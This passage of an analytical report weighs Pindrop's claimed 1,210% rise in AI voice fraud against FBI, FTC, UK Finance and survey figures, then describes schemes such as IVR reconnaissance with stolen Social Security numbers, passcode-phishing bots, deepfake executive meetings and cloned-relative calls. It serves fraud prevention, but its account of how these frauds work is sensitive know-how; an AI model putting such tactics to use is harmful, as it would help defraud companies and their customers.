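Police, regulators, trade bodies and other vendors also publish figures on AI fraud or on fraud in general. None of these figures covers exactly what Pindrop measures, so none can directly confirm or refute the 1,210% rise, but some help in judging its size. The figures fall into four types, based on what they count, and each type has its own gaps and errors.

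| Count | What it misses | What it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged by a detector | Fraud the detector doesn't recognize, and companies that don't use it | Honest callers whose voices are synthetic or recorded |
| Complaints by victims | Victims who don't report, or don't know that the fraudster used AI | Complaints that mention AI for some other reason |
| Survey answers | How many attacks each respondent faced | Suspicions that were wrong |
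| Money | Failed attempts, if it counts losses | Money that nobody took, if it counts exposure |

Different measures of AI fraud can record the same call differently and all be correct, but their figures can't be added together or checked against one another. Suppose a fraudster phones a bank with a cloned voice, learns that the customer has $20,000 in savings, and hangs up when the agent asks for a one-time passcode. A detector may flag one attempt. The exposure is $20,000 and the loss is zero. The customer doesn't complain because she never hears about the call, but the bank's security chief may well say in a survey that the bank has faced a deepfake.

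As far as anyone can tell from Pindrop's description, the 1,210% figure belongs in the first row.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the American public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). The report is the first in its nearly 25-year history to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

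The table below lists the types of crime most relevant to a comparison with Pindrop's figure. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier, usually by email, to divert a company's payments.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | AI share of all losses from this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
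| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| All other types | 6,854 | $78.2m | – |
| No type given | 8,868 | $94.8m | – |

The last row is the difference between the FBI's headline totals and its tables by type of crime. Its tables for complaints of every kind also fall short of the headline total, by about 240,000, and the FBI doesn't explain why.

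Little of this money is clearly connected with voice fraud. Investment scams account for 71% of the total. According to the FBI, criminals use AI in these scams to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake endorsements from celebrities or executives. Losses from complaints that mentioned both AI and cryptocurrency came to $659 million, almost three-quarters of the AI total. Some of the fake endorsements use a cloned voice, but a video advertisement for a bogus coin is very different from a phone call to a bank.

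The FBI describes only one scheme mainly in terms of voice cloning, the "distress" scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims lost over $5 million to it, about half a percent of the AI total, and the FBI doesn't say that all of these cases involved AI. In business email compromise, scammers may use AI to clone a voice on the phone or just to write a good email, and the FBI doesn't separate the two. In job scams, impostors use altered voices in online interviews, but usually to get access to a company's network, so the reported losses are small.

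An impostor might plausibly speak to the victim in any of the five types between investment and "all other types" in the table. Losses from these types total $88 million, so even if every case involved a synthetic voice, these cases would account for only a tenth of AI-related losses.

The FBI's figures don't count against Pindrop's, because the two mostly cover different crimes. In the frauds Pindrop detects, the caller uses a synthetic voice with an employee or a phone menu, and the customer doesn't hear it. A customer who loses money this way can report the loss to the FBI but has no way of knowing what the caller sounded like. The FBI does report about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, but the warning it links to that figure is about criminals who phone or message customers while posing as the bank.

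The AI label is also unreliable. It means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence, so it depends on what the victim noticed and chose to report. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost over $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. That total can't show this by itself, since scammers may not have used AI in most of those cases. But the conclusion is probably right, because someone who receives a fluent message from a stranger has no particular reason to suspect that software wrote it.

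The label could also cover cases in which the criminals used no AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it had sued companies for making false claims about what their AI could earn for customers. Someone who put savings into an AI trading program would naturally mention AI when complaining, even if the program never existed. Because investment scams dominate the total, a modest number of such complaints could inflate it considerably.

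The FTC cited research in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for this underreporting, the agency estimated that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported.

The biggest limitation of the FBI's data for testing the 1,210% figure is that they contain no growth rate for AI fraud, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

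### Pindrop's $1 billion and $40 million

Pindrop has published two dollar figures with its findings. One, reported by CIO Dive, is an estimate that combined losses reached $1 billion. The article doesn't include the method behind the estimate or specify whether it covers AI fraud alone or every kind of fraud against the 50 or more customers in the sample.

If the rough estimate of 9,000 to 19,000 AI frauds in 2025 is right, and they cost $1 billion, the average loss was between $53,000 and $111,000. The average loss in the FBI's account takeover complaints falls within that range, at about $77,000. But people complain to the FBI after they have lost money, while Pindrop's fraud data include failed attempts and calls made only to collect information. The $1 billion figure would be right only if nearly every AI call had led to a loss about as large as the FBI average.

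The $1 billion makes more sense if it covers all fraud. The same rough method gives about 400,000 frauds of every kind in 2025, or $2,500 each. The telephone banking fraud figures in *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body UK Finance, average about £2,700 a case. A third possibility is that the $1 billion is exposure and was wrongly described as losses.

The FBI's $893 million is close to Pindrop's $1 billion only by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm Pindrop's figure. The FBI's figure comes from individuals and businesses across the country, and most of it was lost to investment scams. Pindrop's comes from a few dozen large companies, whose losses might never appear in the FBI's data. For instance, if a bank refunds a customer after an account takeover, the customer has little left to report. Adding the two sums could count some cases twice.

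The other sum is the more than $40 million exposed at the unnamed healthcare provider that received 15,000 bot calls. That is about $2,700 a call, a believable balance for a health savings account. Pindrop has not said how much of the money, if any, the callers took.

Losses can be much smaller than exposure, especially when the callers are bots that mostly check balances. UK Finance reports that in 2025 British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorized fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment. If the callers to the healthcare provider had tried to take the full $40 million, and the provider had stopped the same proportion, it would have lost about $12 million. The real loss may have been far smaller, because exposure also includes money in accounts that a caller looked at and left alone.

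A security chief who uses exposure to justify buying a detector should also ask how much money was taken. Exposure is useful for judging how bad an attack could have been, but it can't be compared with the detector's price as if it were money saved.

### Surveys of companies and consumers

In Pindrop's September 2026 survey of more than 250 American security leaders, 74% reported an actual or suspected deepfake attack in the past year. The survey covers video meetings, job interviews and IT help desk calls as well as ordinary phone calls.

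About a quarter of the affected organizations put the cost of a single incident at $1 million or more. Palmer (2026) explained in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* that this cost includes the time and resources staff spent responding, as well as direct losses. But he also called it "losses of over $1m", which a reader could take to mean that criminals stole that much. Pogorelec kept to "total costs", as did Pindrop in the press release that IT Business Net carried.

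These answers are hard to reconcile with the FBI's data. If 250 people responded, about 185 had met or suspected a deepfake, and around 46 of them reported an incident that cost at least $1 million. That adds up to at least $46 million from one small survey. In all of 2025, the FBI received only 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million. Companies may prefer not to tell the FBI about such incidents, and the survey counted a broader range of costs and covered a later period. Security leaders who had suffered an expensive attack may also have been more willing to answer a survey about deepfakes.

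Other surveys of companies have produced very different results:

- Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), from the research and advisory company, reports that 43% of 302 cybersecurity leaders had experienced at least one deepfake audio call, and 37% had met deepfakes in video calls.
- In September 2026, Wilson (2026), in *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*, covered an American survey in which the share was about 25%.
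- Modulate's *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026*, a survey of more than 150 leaders in finance and online retail by another vendor, has 84% facing "sophisticated voice attacks" in the past year, a phrase that doesn't require AI.

The share of organizations affected ranges from 25% to 84%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as an attack. Pindrop's 74% is near the top, and it probably differs from Gartner's figure partly because Pindrop included suspected attacks.

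The cost estimates vary even more. In Modulate's survey, 53% of respondents said that a single incident cost between $5,000 and $25,000 or more. Pindrop's $1 million is at least 40 times $25,000. Modulate's respondents may have been thinking about individual fraudulent calls to a contact center, and Pindrop's about the impersonation of an executive or a breach of a company network. For a bank estimating the cost of AI fraud in its contact center, Modulate's range looks more relevant, but it is a poor basis for a budget because it has no upper limit.

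Consumers also report many deepfake calls. Hiya, which sells call protection and software for detecting AI voices, surveyed more than 12,000 people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse, both in volume and in targeting*, 31% said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past 12 months, and another 15% didn't know whether they had. Hiya describes deepfake voice calls as those in which a scammer clones the voice of someone the victim recognizes.

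If 31% of American adults had received a deepfake call, there would be roughly 80 million recipients, more than 3,000 for every AI-related complaint to the FBI. Most of them presumably lost no money and had no reason to complain. But Hiya had no recordings to check, and respondents could easily have counted an ordinary robocall or a human impostor on a bad line. People who never realized the voice was fake would have answered no. The survey is better evidence of how worried people are about deepfake calls than of how many they receive.

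Surveys that ask companies whether they have had a deepfake call are a weak check on a growth rate, because a company that had one last year and 13 this year would answer yes both times.

### Growth in other counts

Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reported that 41% of chief information security officers (CISOs) in Gartner's 2026 research had been hit by such calls, down from 43% a year earlier. A survey of about 300 people has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. If Gartner asked the same question both years, deepfake calls did not spread to many more organizations while Pindrop was reporting a steep rise in attacks. The attacks could still have multiplied at companies that criminals were already targeting, such as large banks.

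Vendors that count fraud attempts generally report growth, but often in something other than voice fraud. The identity verification company Shufti projects a 495% rise in deepfake identity fraud for 2026. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) explains that Shufti tracks attempts worldwide to pass identity checks with fake faces, videos or documents. Shufti's four categories don't include voice.

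Shufti's breakdown also shows how one small category can account for most of a headline figure. Fake documents made up 11.9% of the deepfake fraud it recorded in 2025, and it expects them to increase fortyfold. That accounts for about 463 of the 495 percentage points of projected growth. Wholly synthetic faces, at 42.3% of the total and with expected growth of 73%, account for another 31. Shufti's projection therefore implies hardly any growth in live video deepfakes and face swaps, which are the kinds closest to a live impersonation and together made up nearly half of the 2025 total. Pindrop's 1,210% rise could be similarly uneven across types of voice.

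Like the vendors' counts, a survey by Trustpair, which sells software to prevent payment fraud, suggests that AI fraud is rising. CIO Dive reported that 71% of the American companies surveyed had seen AI-powered fraud attempts increase over the past year, but that figure doesn't measure how large the increase was.

Official fraud figures have grown far more slowly than Pindrop's, and they don't separate out AI. The FTC said consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from just over $12 billion. Its database includes complaints from the FBI, so the two agencies' totals overlap. In a release on impostor scams, the FTC (2026) reported that losses to people posing as businesses rose about 15%, from $866 million to nearly $1 billion, and losses to people posing as government officials rose about 17%, from $789 million to about $920 million. Many of these scams began with a text,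 an email or a social media post, so the figures are only a rough guide to phone fraud.

Britain's data on telephone banking fraud cover a crime much closer to the one Pindrop measures. In this fraud, a criminal uses stolen details to get into a customer's account by phone and moves money out. UK Finance collects the figures directly from its members under agreed definitions, and counts a case only if it caused a loss. Cases fell by 22% in 2025, to 2,904, and losses fell by 53%, to £7.9 million, both the lowest on record. UK Finance credits voice authentication software with some of the fall, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone.

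Banks blocking a larger share of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because the value of attempted fraud also fell. UK Finance doesn't publish blocked attempts for telephone banking alone, but across telephone, online and mobile banking, banks stopped £240 million and lost £104 million. Criminals therefore tried to take about £345 million, roughly 16% less than the £409 million they tried to take in 2024. The number of successful frauds still rose by 11% because of growth in mobile banking, so money and case counts can move in opposite directions even within one well-run dataset.

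Two other types of British fraud in which a cloned voice could be useful also declined. Scams by people posing as the police or a bank fell by 23%, to 6,016 cases, and those by people posing as a chief executive or other senior official fell by 29%, to 197. The scams that grew were mostly ones in which the victim willingly pays a criminal for an investment, a purchase or a supposed romance. Ruth Ray, who leads UK Finance's work on economic crime, described uses of AI that involve text more than voice. She said in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* that AI makes fraud easier by improving criminals' messages and helping them put up convincing websites.

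In a foreword to the British report, the vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025, based on BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions. Yet the number of confirmed cases in which customers were tricked into sending money rose by only 7%. Banks may have stopped most of the extra attempts, or BioCatch may have become better at spotting them. The nine institutions could also be unusual. A similar gap between what Pindrop's software flags and what its customers lose would not be surprising.

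These national figures can't show whether AI fraud rose thirteenfold, because a rise from such a low base would have a relatively small effect on them. If AI fraud made up 0.90% of all fraud at the start of 2025 and everything else stayed the same, a 1,210% rise would add only 11% to the total. Starting from 1.95%, it would add 24%. The official totals could rise by that much if Pindrop's figure were right, but also if AI fraud hadn't grown at all. Pindrop, Shufti and Trustpair all say AI fraud is increasing, but they disagree on how fast, and all three sell fraud protection.

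The official figures are more useful for checking Pindrop's other growth rate, the near tripling of traditional fraud. Traditional fraud makes up almost all fraud, so a real increase of that size should be easier to see in other data. Reported losses in the United States rose by about a quarter, and telephone banking fraud in Britain fell. The comparison is indirect, because phone fraud against American banks could have been much worse than the FTC's consumer reports show. But it adds some support to the view that wider coverage explains most of the tripling, which in turn supports the lower estimate of a roughly fourfold rise in AI fraud per call.

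## Recognizing how the frauds are carried out

AI fraud, as Pindrop uses the term, takes place on calls to a company's contact center, where the caller usually wants information, control of an account or a refund. Most cases that make the news happen elsewhere, such as when an employee takes orders from a fake executive on WhatsApp or Zoom, a stranger attends an online job interview under a false identity, or a parent hears what sounds like a kidnapped child. These cases probably contribute little or nothing to the 1,210% figure, but companies still have to defend against them, and a defense that works in the contact center may do nothing to protect the finance department.

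### Contact-center reconnaissance and account takeover

An account takeover often starts with what fraud teams call reconnaissance, a call made to gather information rather than to steal anything. Someone who has bought a list of stolen Social Security numbers doesn't know which of them belong to a particular bank's customers, or how much money those customers have. An interactive voice response (IVR) system that reads out the balance when a caller gives a customer's Social Security number can reveal both.

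Pindrop's 2025 report describes one person who phoned a large regional bank nine times over three days from the same number, spent 137 minutes in its automated phone system (IVR) and tested more than 400 Social Security numbers. That is about 20 seconds per number, slow enough for one person with a keypad, and Pindrop mentions neither a synthetic voice nor a bot. This would count as only nine fraudulent calls, although the caller tested the details of hundreds of people.

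The people who collect the data may not be the ones who use it. At another regional bank, a fraud ring placed hundreds of calls a month, asked for accounts by Social Security number and then asked for the balances. It did not try to hide its phone numbers or take over an account. Pindrop concluded that the ring was probably selling what it learned to other groups. If so, the later theft would come from a different phone and voice, and the bank could easily miss the connection.

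The next stage is a call to a human agent. At a West Coast insurer, callers from abroad gave one Social Security number after another and hung up quickly if none matched an active policy. When one did, they confidently answered the KBA questions and asked how to withdraw money, which forms they needed and whether an employer had to fill in any part.

A caller to one of the largest US brokerage firms phoned several times a day, switched numbers every few days and asked for password resets. Once inside an account, the caller ordered wire transfers, often for tens of thousands of dollars. When the firm blocked a transfer, the caller phoned repeatedly to press agents to release it. Such requests are also common at banks. In Pindrop's research, 34% of account takeover calls were attempts to lift a restriction or push through a blocked payment, and another 19% were attempts to gain access to online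 banking.

The brokerage caller kept passing KBA even though the caller's voice did not seem to match the customer's demographic profile. Voice modulation could have hidden that mismatch, which was one of the few clues the agents had. Hiding such mismatches is probably AI's main contribution to calls with an agent, unless the company uses voice authentication. The fraudster may then need to clone the customer's voice. In the IVR, AI mostly increases the volume of calls, which a simple program can also do.

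If the bank sends a one-time passcode, the fraudster must also get it from the customer. The man who phoned the Midwest credit union got it by text message during the call. Criminals also sell bots that phone the customer, display the bank's number and ask for the code in an automated message. Because the bot calls the customer rather than the bank, a detector at the bank would miss it.

In healthcare, the same route leads to health savings accounts (HSAs) and flexible spending accounts (FSAs), which hold untaxed money for medical costs. Pindrop's February 2026 report describes calls to the large provider that Pindrop believed, on indirect evidence, came from bots. Pindrop says the callers used the IVR to check Social Security numbers, dates of birth, balances and past transactions, and could also learn which menu options triggered a security check. The fraudsters then used this information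 to persuade agents to give them control of accounts, and in some cases reached the savings. Pindrop doesn't say whether a bot or a person spoke to the agents. It also doesn't trace any one member's account from the first probe to the takeover, so its account of how the stages connect is plausible but hard to check.

Reconnaissance is easier to recognize from a pattern of calls than from the sound of a single call. The clearest sign is a caller using one phone number to ask about many customers, especially if the caller spends a long time in the menu and never completes a transaction. False caller ID is a less useful sign because Pindrop found it in only about one in six of 4,635 confirmed fraud calls, with rates at individual companies ranging from 2% to 25%.

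On a call with an agent, warning signs include a long pause before the caller reads out a one-time passcode and a passcode sent to a different phone from the one the caller is using. A request to remove a fraud block deserves suspicion even if the caller has answered every question correctly.

Insurers may see less reconnaissance before a theft. Phishing and reconnaissance made up 23% of their fraud cases, about half the share across all of Pindrop's customers. Pindrop says this is because a policy's value changes little, so fraudsters have less reason to keep checking it.

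### Refund fraud in retail

A refund fraudster claims that a package never arrived, or starts a return, and asks for the money back. Each claim is small enough to avoid a review. Pindrop put the usual loss at $100 to $250 in 2025, and said fraudsters were building up or buying thousands of accounts in good standing to make claims from.

The best-documented case involves a global retailer that received tens of thousands of fraudulent refund requests a month. Callers began with a friendly greeting and said a package was missing. After the agent verified them, they repeated the claim in nearly the same words: "I didn't receive the package. Can you give me a refund?" Known fraudsters called an average of about ten times a month and changed numbers every few calls.

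Pindrop's judgment that these callers were people using text-to-speech, not bots, seems reasonable. Typing a reply and converting it to speech would explain their pauses of 10 to 20 seconds, though a slow automated system might have caused similar delays. Text-to-speech did not let them work much faster, because someone still had to stay on every call.

If each caller made ten calls a month, 20,000 monthly requests would take 2,000 callers. The suspected ring may have been smaller, because one person who switches between synthetic voices can look like several callers. If the retailer had paid 20,000 such claims a month at the usual amounts, it would have lost between $2 million and $5 million a month. Pindrop doesn't say how many claims the retailer paid.

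Pindrop's February 2026 report described a more automated version, in which bots file the return requests on retailers' websites. In its example of a $21 return, a fraudster would need nearly 48,000 returns to make $1 million, which is only practical with automation. Pindrop doesn't name any retailer where this happened, and its call data doesn't cover such bots.

An agent on a single call might notice long pauses or a stilted script, but a pause alone proves little, since an honest customer may be using a translation tool. Comparing calls gives stronger evidence, because thousands of real customers would not all describe a missing package in the same words.

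Some callers openly present themselves as software. Pindrop reported that a major US retailer had seen a surge in attackers who posed as virtual legal assistants and asked to close customers' accounts on their behalf. An artificial voice would make that story more believable. The report also says that virtual assistants already phone companies with such requests and may soon be legitimate. The retailer therefore needs to check whether the customer authorized the request, which it cannot learn by detecting a synthetic voice.

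### Fake executives in calls and meetings

Scammers have long impersonated executives in business email compromise. AI lets them add a familiar voice, and sometimes a face, to the request for payment. The preparation often requires no AI. According to *Week 4* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, scammers study LinkedIn, company websites and the commercial register to learn who can make payments, who can order them and who is away.

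The best-known case happened in Hong Kong in January 2024. Fortune (2024) identified the victim as Arup, a British engineering and design firm. An employee received an email in the name of the chief financial officer at the UK head office, inviting them to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. After the meeting, the employee sent about HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported 15 transfers totaling US$26 million.

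The police believe the scammers recorded the deepfake meeting in advance, though people often describe it as a live conversation. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, says the scammers made the video from public clips of the executive and did not interact with the employee during the meeting. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed the fraud. The scammers ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

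Accounts also differ on the size of the loss. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, put it at nearly HK$25 million, or US$3.2 million, about an eighth of the official figure. They may have mistaken US dollars for Hong Kong dollars.

A Singapore case from March 2025 shows how the stages fit together. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), it unfolded over five days:

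- **24 March.** The finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. The message concerned a restructuring and told him to expect a video meeting in two days. A supposed lawyer then phoned, stressed the need for secrecy and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- **25 March.** The scammers moved the meeting forward to that day. On Zoom, the director saw deepfakes of the chief executive and others.
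- **26 March.** He sent more than US$499,000 to a local company account that the scammers controlled. They moved almost all of it to Hong Kong.
- **27 March.** They asked for another US$1.4 million. He became suspicious and alerted his bank.
- **28 March.** Police in Hong Kong froze the money that had arrived there, and police in Singapore seized the rest.

The fake lawyer and the non-disclosure agreement mattered as much as the deepfakes, because they gave the director a reason not to ask colleagues about the payment. Another reason lawyers appear so often in these frauds, according to the NCSC, is that an employee knows how the boss speaks and writes but has little to compare a lawyer with, so a less convincing impersonation can succeed.

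Scammers used the same combination in Singapore in May 2026, this time impersonating politicians. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a WhatsApp message, sent in the name of the Secretary to the Cabinet, that invited the victim to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The Zoom call appeared to include the president, foreign officials and representatives of large financial firms, all discussing the Strait of Hormuz. It ended with a deepfake of Wong acknowledging that the victim had attended. A fake lawyer then contacted the victim and asked for money. The victim sent S$4.9 million before discovering the fraud, according to Fintech News Singapore.

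Police who examined the footage found three signs of manipulation. The speech didn't match the speakers' lips, all of it came from a single Zoom account, and the background was distorted, with part of the Zoom logo hidden. The single account is the most useful sign because it doesn't depend on the quality of the deepfake. Participants can see which account is speaking, although better-organized scammers could use several. The video also mentioned the victim personally, which shows that a video prepared in advance can still seem live.

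Other scammers use only the phone. In January 2026 the NCSC reported that a company in the Swiss canton of Schwyz had lost several million francs to scammers using a cloned voice. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* adds that the voice resembled a trusted business partner's, and that the scammers called several times over two weeks. The businessman discovered the fraud only after he had made several transfers to an account in Asia.

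The NCSC considered fake video meetings too complex for widespread use at that time, and said attackers were concentrating on phone calls and voice cloning. The well-documented cases suggest the opposite, perhaps because a video meeting with fake executives attracts more coverage than a phone call. It also leaves more evidence, since someone may keep the footage.

The largest recent alleged fraud used a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reported in November that American authorities had charged three people over the scheme. Federal prosecutors in New York say the three and their co-conspirators took the $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, lists some of the reported losses: about $11.5 million at a British technology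 company, $5.2 million at a pet food company in Florida, nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system and about $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company. None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny them.

Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) covers the same case. Its figure is different almost certainly because the magazine is Australian and uses Australian dollars. If the prosecutors are right, one group took more than four times the $30 million that the FBI linked to AI in business email compromise during 2025, though over a longer period. That would support the view that many AI-enabled cases don't get the FBI's AI label.

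Scammers also impersonate people outside the victim's company. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million, or nearly US$19 million. The scammers used deepfakes to pose as an acquaintance of the victim and redirected a transfer of virtual assets.

A finance employee can recognize these frauds more reliably from the circumstances of the payment than from the face or voice. The fraudsters move contact to WhatsApp, say nobody else can know because the deal is confidential, hand over to an unfamiliar lawyer, and have the money sent to a new account. Jagtiani and colleagues write that deepfake attacks often finish in under 90 minutes, but the victims in these cases had much longer to check. The finance director in Singapore made his payment two days after the first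 message, and the calls in Schwyz went on for two weeks.

### Fake job candidates

In this scheme, someone applies for a remote job under a false identity, passes an online interview and gains access to the employer's network. The aim may be to collect a salary, steal data or give other criminals access. AI can change the candidate's voice or face during the interview to help hide an accent or maintain the false identity.

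The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists signs of fraud such as lips and movements that don't quite match the candidate's speech, or a cough or sneeze that is audible but not visible. A poor connection can also put sound and picture out of sync, so these signs justify another check more than a rejection.

The main documented example of fake remote workers comes from North Korea, which reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs and earn money for its weapons programs. The FBI identified dozens of companies that had fallen victim to the scheme. Some of the workers also used their access to steal company data and help other cybercriminals. But the FBI does not say how many of them used altered voices, or whether any did so at the companies it identified, and a worker can deceive an employer with stolen documents and an unaltered voice.

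The FBI's wording on AI is also cautious. It refers to the use of "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes" in interviews and gives no count of cases. But SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade article about the same data, describes "widespread use of voice spoofing and video deepfakes".

The FBI's 691 AI-related employment complaints are not a count of fake candidates. The employment category must include job seekers cheated by fake employers, because people aged 17 or younger reported losing more than $100,000 to employment fraud in 2025. An employer who unknowingly hired an impostor might also never file a complaint.

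### Cloned voices of relatives

In a distress scam, the caller may pose as a relative who has had an accident or been arrested, or as a kidnapper demanding a ransom. The caller insists on immediate payment, before the victim can find out where the relative really is.

Criminals ran this fraud long before voice cloning, often by posing as a grandchild and using tears or a bad line to hide the difference in voice. A clone makes the first few seconds of the call more convincing. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion says a familiar voice lowers people's defenses, according to *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). The FBI says the scam is spreading to impersonations of other relatives and close friends, and to other kinds of emergency.

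In September 2026, Greek police uncovered a group whose members had assigned roles and used AI tools to clone the voices of victims' relatives, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). Police arrested two members in Nea Ionia, near Athens, and estimated that the group had gained more than €1 million from fraud and theft. That estimate covers everything the group stole, so it does not show how much it gained by using cloned voices.

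Scammers can keep up the pressure for hours. Y102.5 Charleston's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) reports that a California mother lost $5,400 in a five-hour kidnapping hoax by scammers who used a clone of her daughter's voice.

It is often hard to know whether the voice in such a case was cloned. Few families record the call, and a frightened parent may mistake a stranger's sobs for their child's. If police find cloning tools, that is much better evidence than the victim's memory. Whether or not the voice is cloned, the warning signs are an urgent demand for money and pressure not to hang up, and calling the relative can expose the fraud.

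### Which schemes need a clone

The schemes differ in how closely the voice must resemble a real person's. The table lists the usual form of each. All of them have worked, or could work, without AI.

| Scheme | Voice the fraudster needs | What AI mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing stolen data in an IVR | Often none, because keypad tones are enough | Volume |
| Account takeover through an agent | Any voice that fits the customer, or a clone if the company uses voice authentication | A disguise |
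| Refund claims by phone | Any voice the agent can understand | Fluent speech and a disguise |
| Fake executive or business partner | A particular person's, if the victim knows it | A familiar voice or face |
| Fake lawyer | Any professional-sounding voice | Little |
| Fake job candidate | Any voice that fits the application | A disguise |
| Relative in distress | A particular relative's, though a rough imitation may do | A familiar voice |

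A voice clone matters most when the victim already knows the person, but scammers may use one even when they don't need to. In October, Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* that scammers had cloned a specific sheriff's voice to impersonate him. Most people have never spoken to their sheriff, so a confident stranger might have done just as well, except with people who knew his voice or looked up a recording of it.

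Fraudsters who impersonate executives don't always need a cloned voice either, and many still use only email. The Swiss authorities received 971 reports of executive impersonation fraud in 2025, up from 719 the year before, but they didn't separate out the cases that involved AI.

Most of the schemes that Pindrop can observe require only a plausible voice or no voice at all. A bank agent has usually never spoken to the customer and so can't tell from memory whether the caller sounds like them. AI fraud against contact centers could therefore grow many times over without any increase in the cloning of customers' voices. Keeping recordings of your voice off the internet may help protect you from a fake kidnapping call, but it would do little to stop a stranger with your Social Security number from phoning your bank.

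## Testing the explanation that faster speech models caused the rise

Pindrop's most detailed explanation for the rise in AI fraud is that software became able to hold a long phone conversation in 2025. Shahbuddin (2026), a Pindrop product director, makes this argument in *FS-ISAC 2026*, an article that followed his talk at a security conference for financial firms. He writes that synthetic voices already sounded natural before 2025, so the rise would have come earlier if realism had been the obstacle. An impostor also has to sustain the conversation for several minutes, remember earlier answers and reply without odd pauses. In his account, software gained enough memory to do this in late 2024 or early 2025, and enough speed during 2025.

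### How much memory a call needs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and speech models divide sound into tokens too. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Everything both speakers say uses up part of it, and when the window is full, the model loses track of what it said earlier.

Shahbuddin estimates that a customer's call to a financial company takes 60 to 150 turns, at 250 to 300 tokens a turn. The shortest calls would therefore need 15,000 to 18,000 tokens, and the longest would need 37,500 to 45,000. He says that until late 2024, live speech systems rarely had a stable context window of even 32,000 tokens, which would be too small for the longest calls.

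His estimate of 250 tokens per turn is too high for a system that stores the conversation as text. In English, that is roughly 190 words, which take more than a minute to say. Sixty turns of that length would last over an hour, not the several minutes he describes. The estimate is more plausible for a model that stores sound, because a recording usually takes more tokens than a transcript of the same words.

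Fraudsters could therefore avoid much of the memory problem by using transcripts. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental bot, ViKing, that did this when it phoned volunteers and tried to get confidential information from them. Its calls lasted 160 seconds on average and used about 2,900 tokens of input, less than a tenth of the 32,000-token limit, so a bank call could be several times longer and still fit. Shahbuddin's case rests mainly on speed, because he acknowledges that models with large context windows already existed but says they could not hold a fast spoken conversation.

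### Pipelines and speech-to-speech models

ViKing is a pipeline, the older design for a voice bot. After the other person stops talking, one program turns the speech into text, a language model generates a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. Each step adds delay. A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly, and some can do both at once. According to Shahbuddin, this keeps the voice steadier from one turn to the next and makes interruptions easier to handle.

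Independent tests support him on interruptions. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested two pipelines and OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Live in freight price negotiations with a recorded caller. When the caller murmured something like "uh-huh" while the bot was speaking, the pipelines stopped 47 times out of 50. GPT-Live stopped 20 times out of 29, although it also often paused when nobody had spoken. In five of 30 calls, a pipeline treated an "ok" spoken over it as agreement and closed the deal. In another test, *InteractionBench* (2026), a pipeline answered more spoken tasks correctly than the six other systems but started talking every time the user paused.

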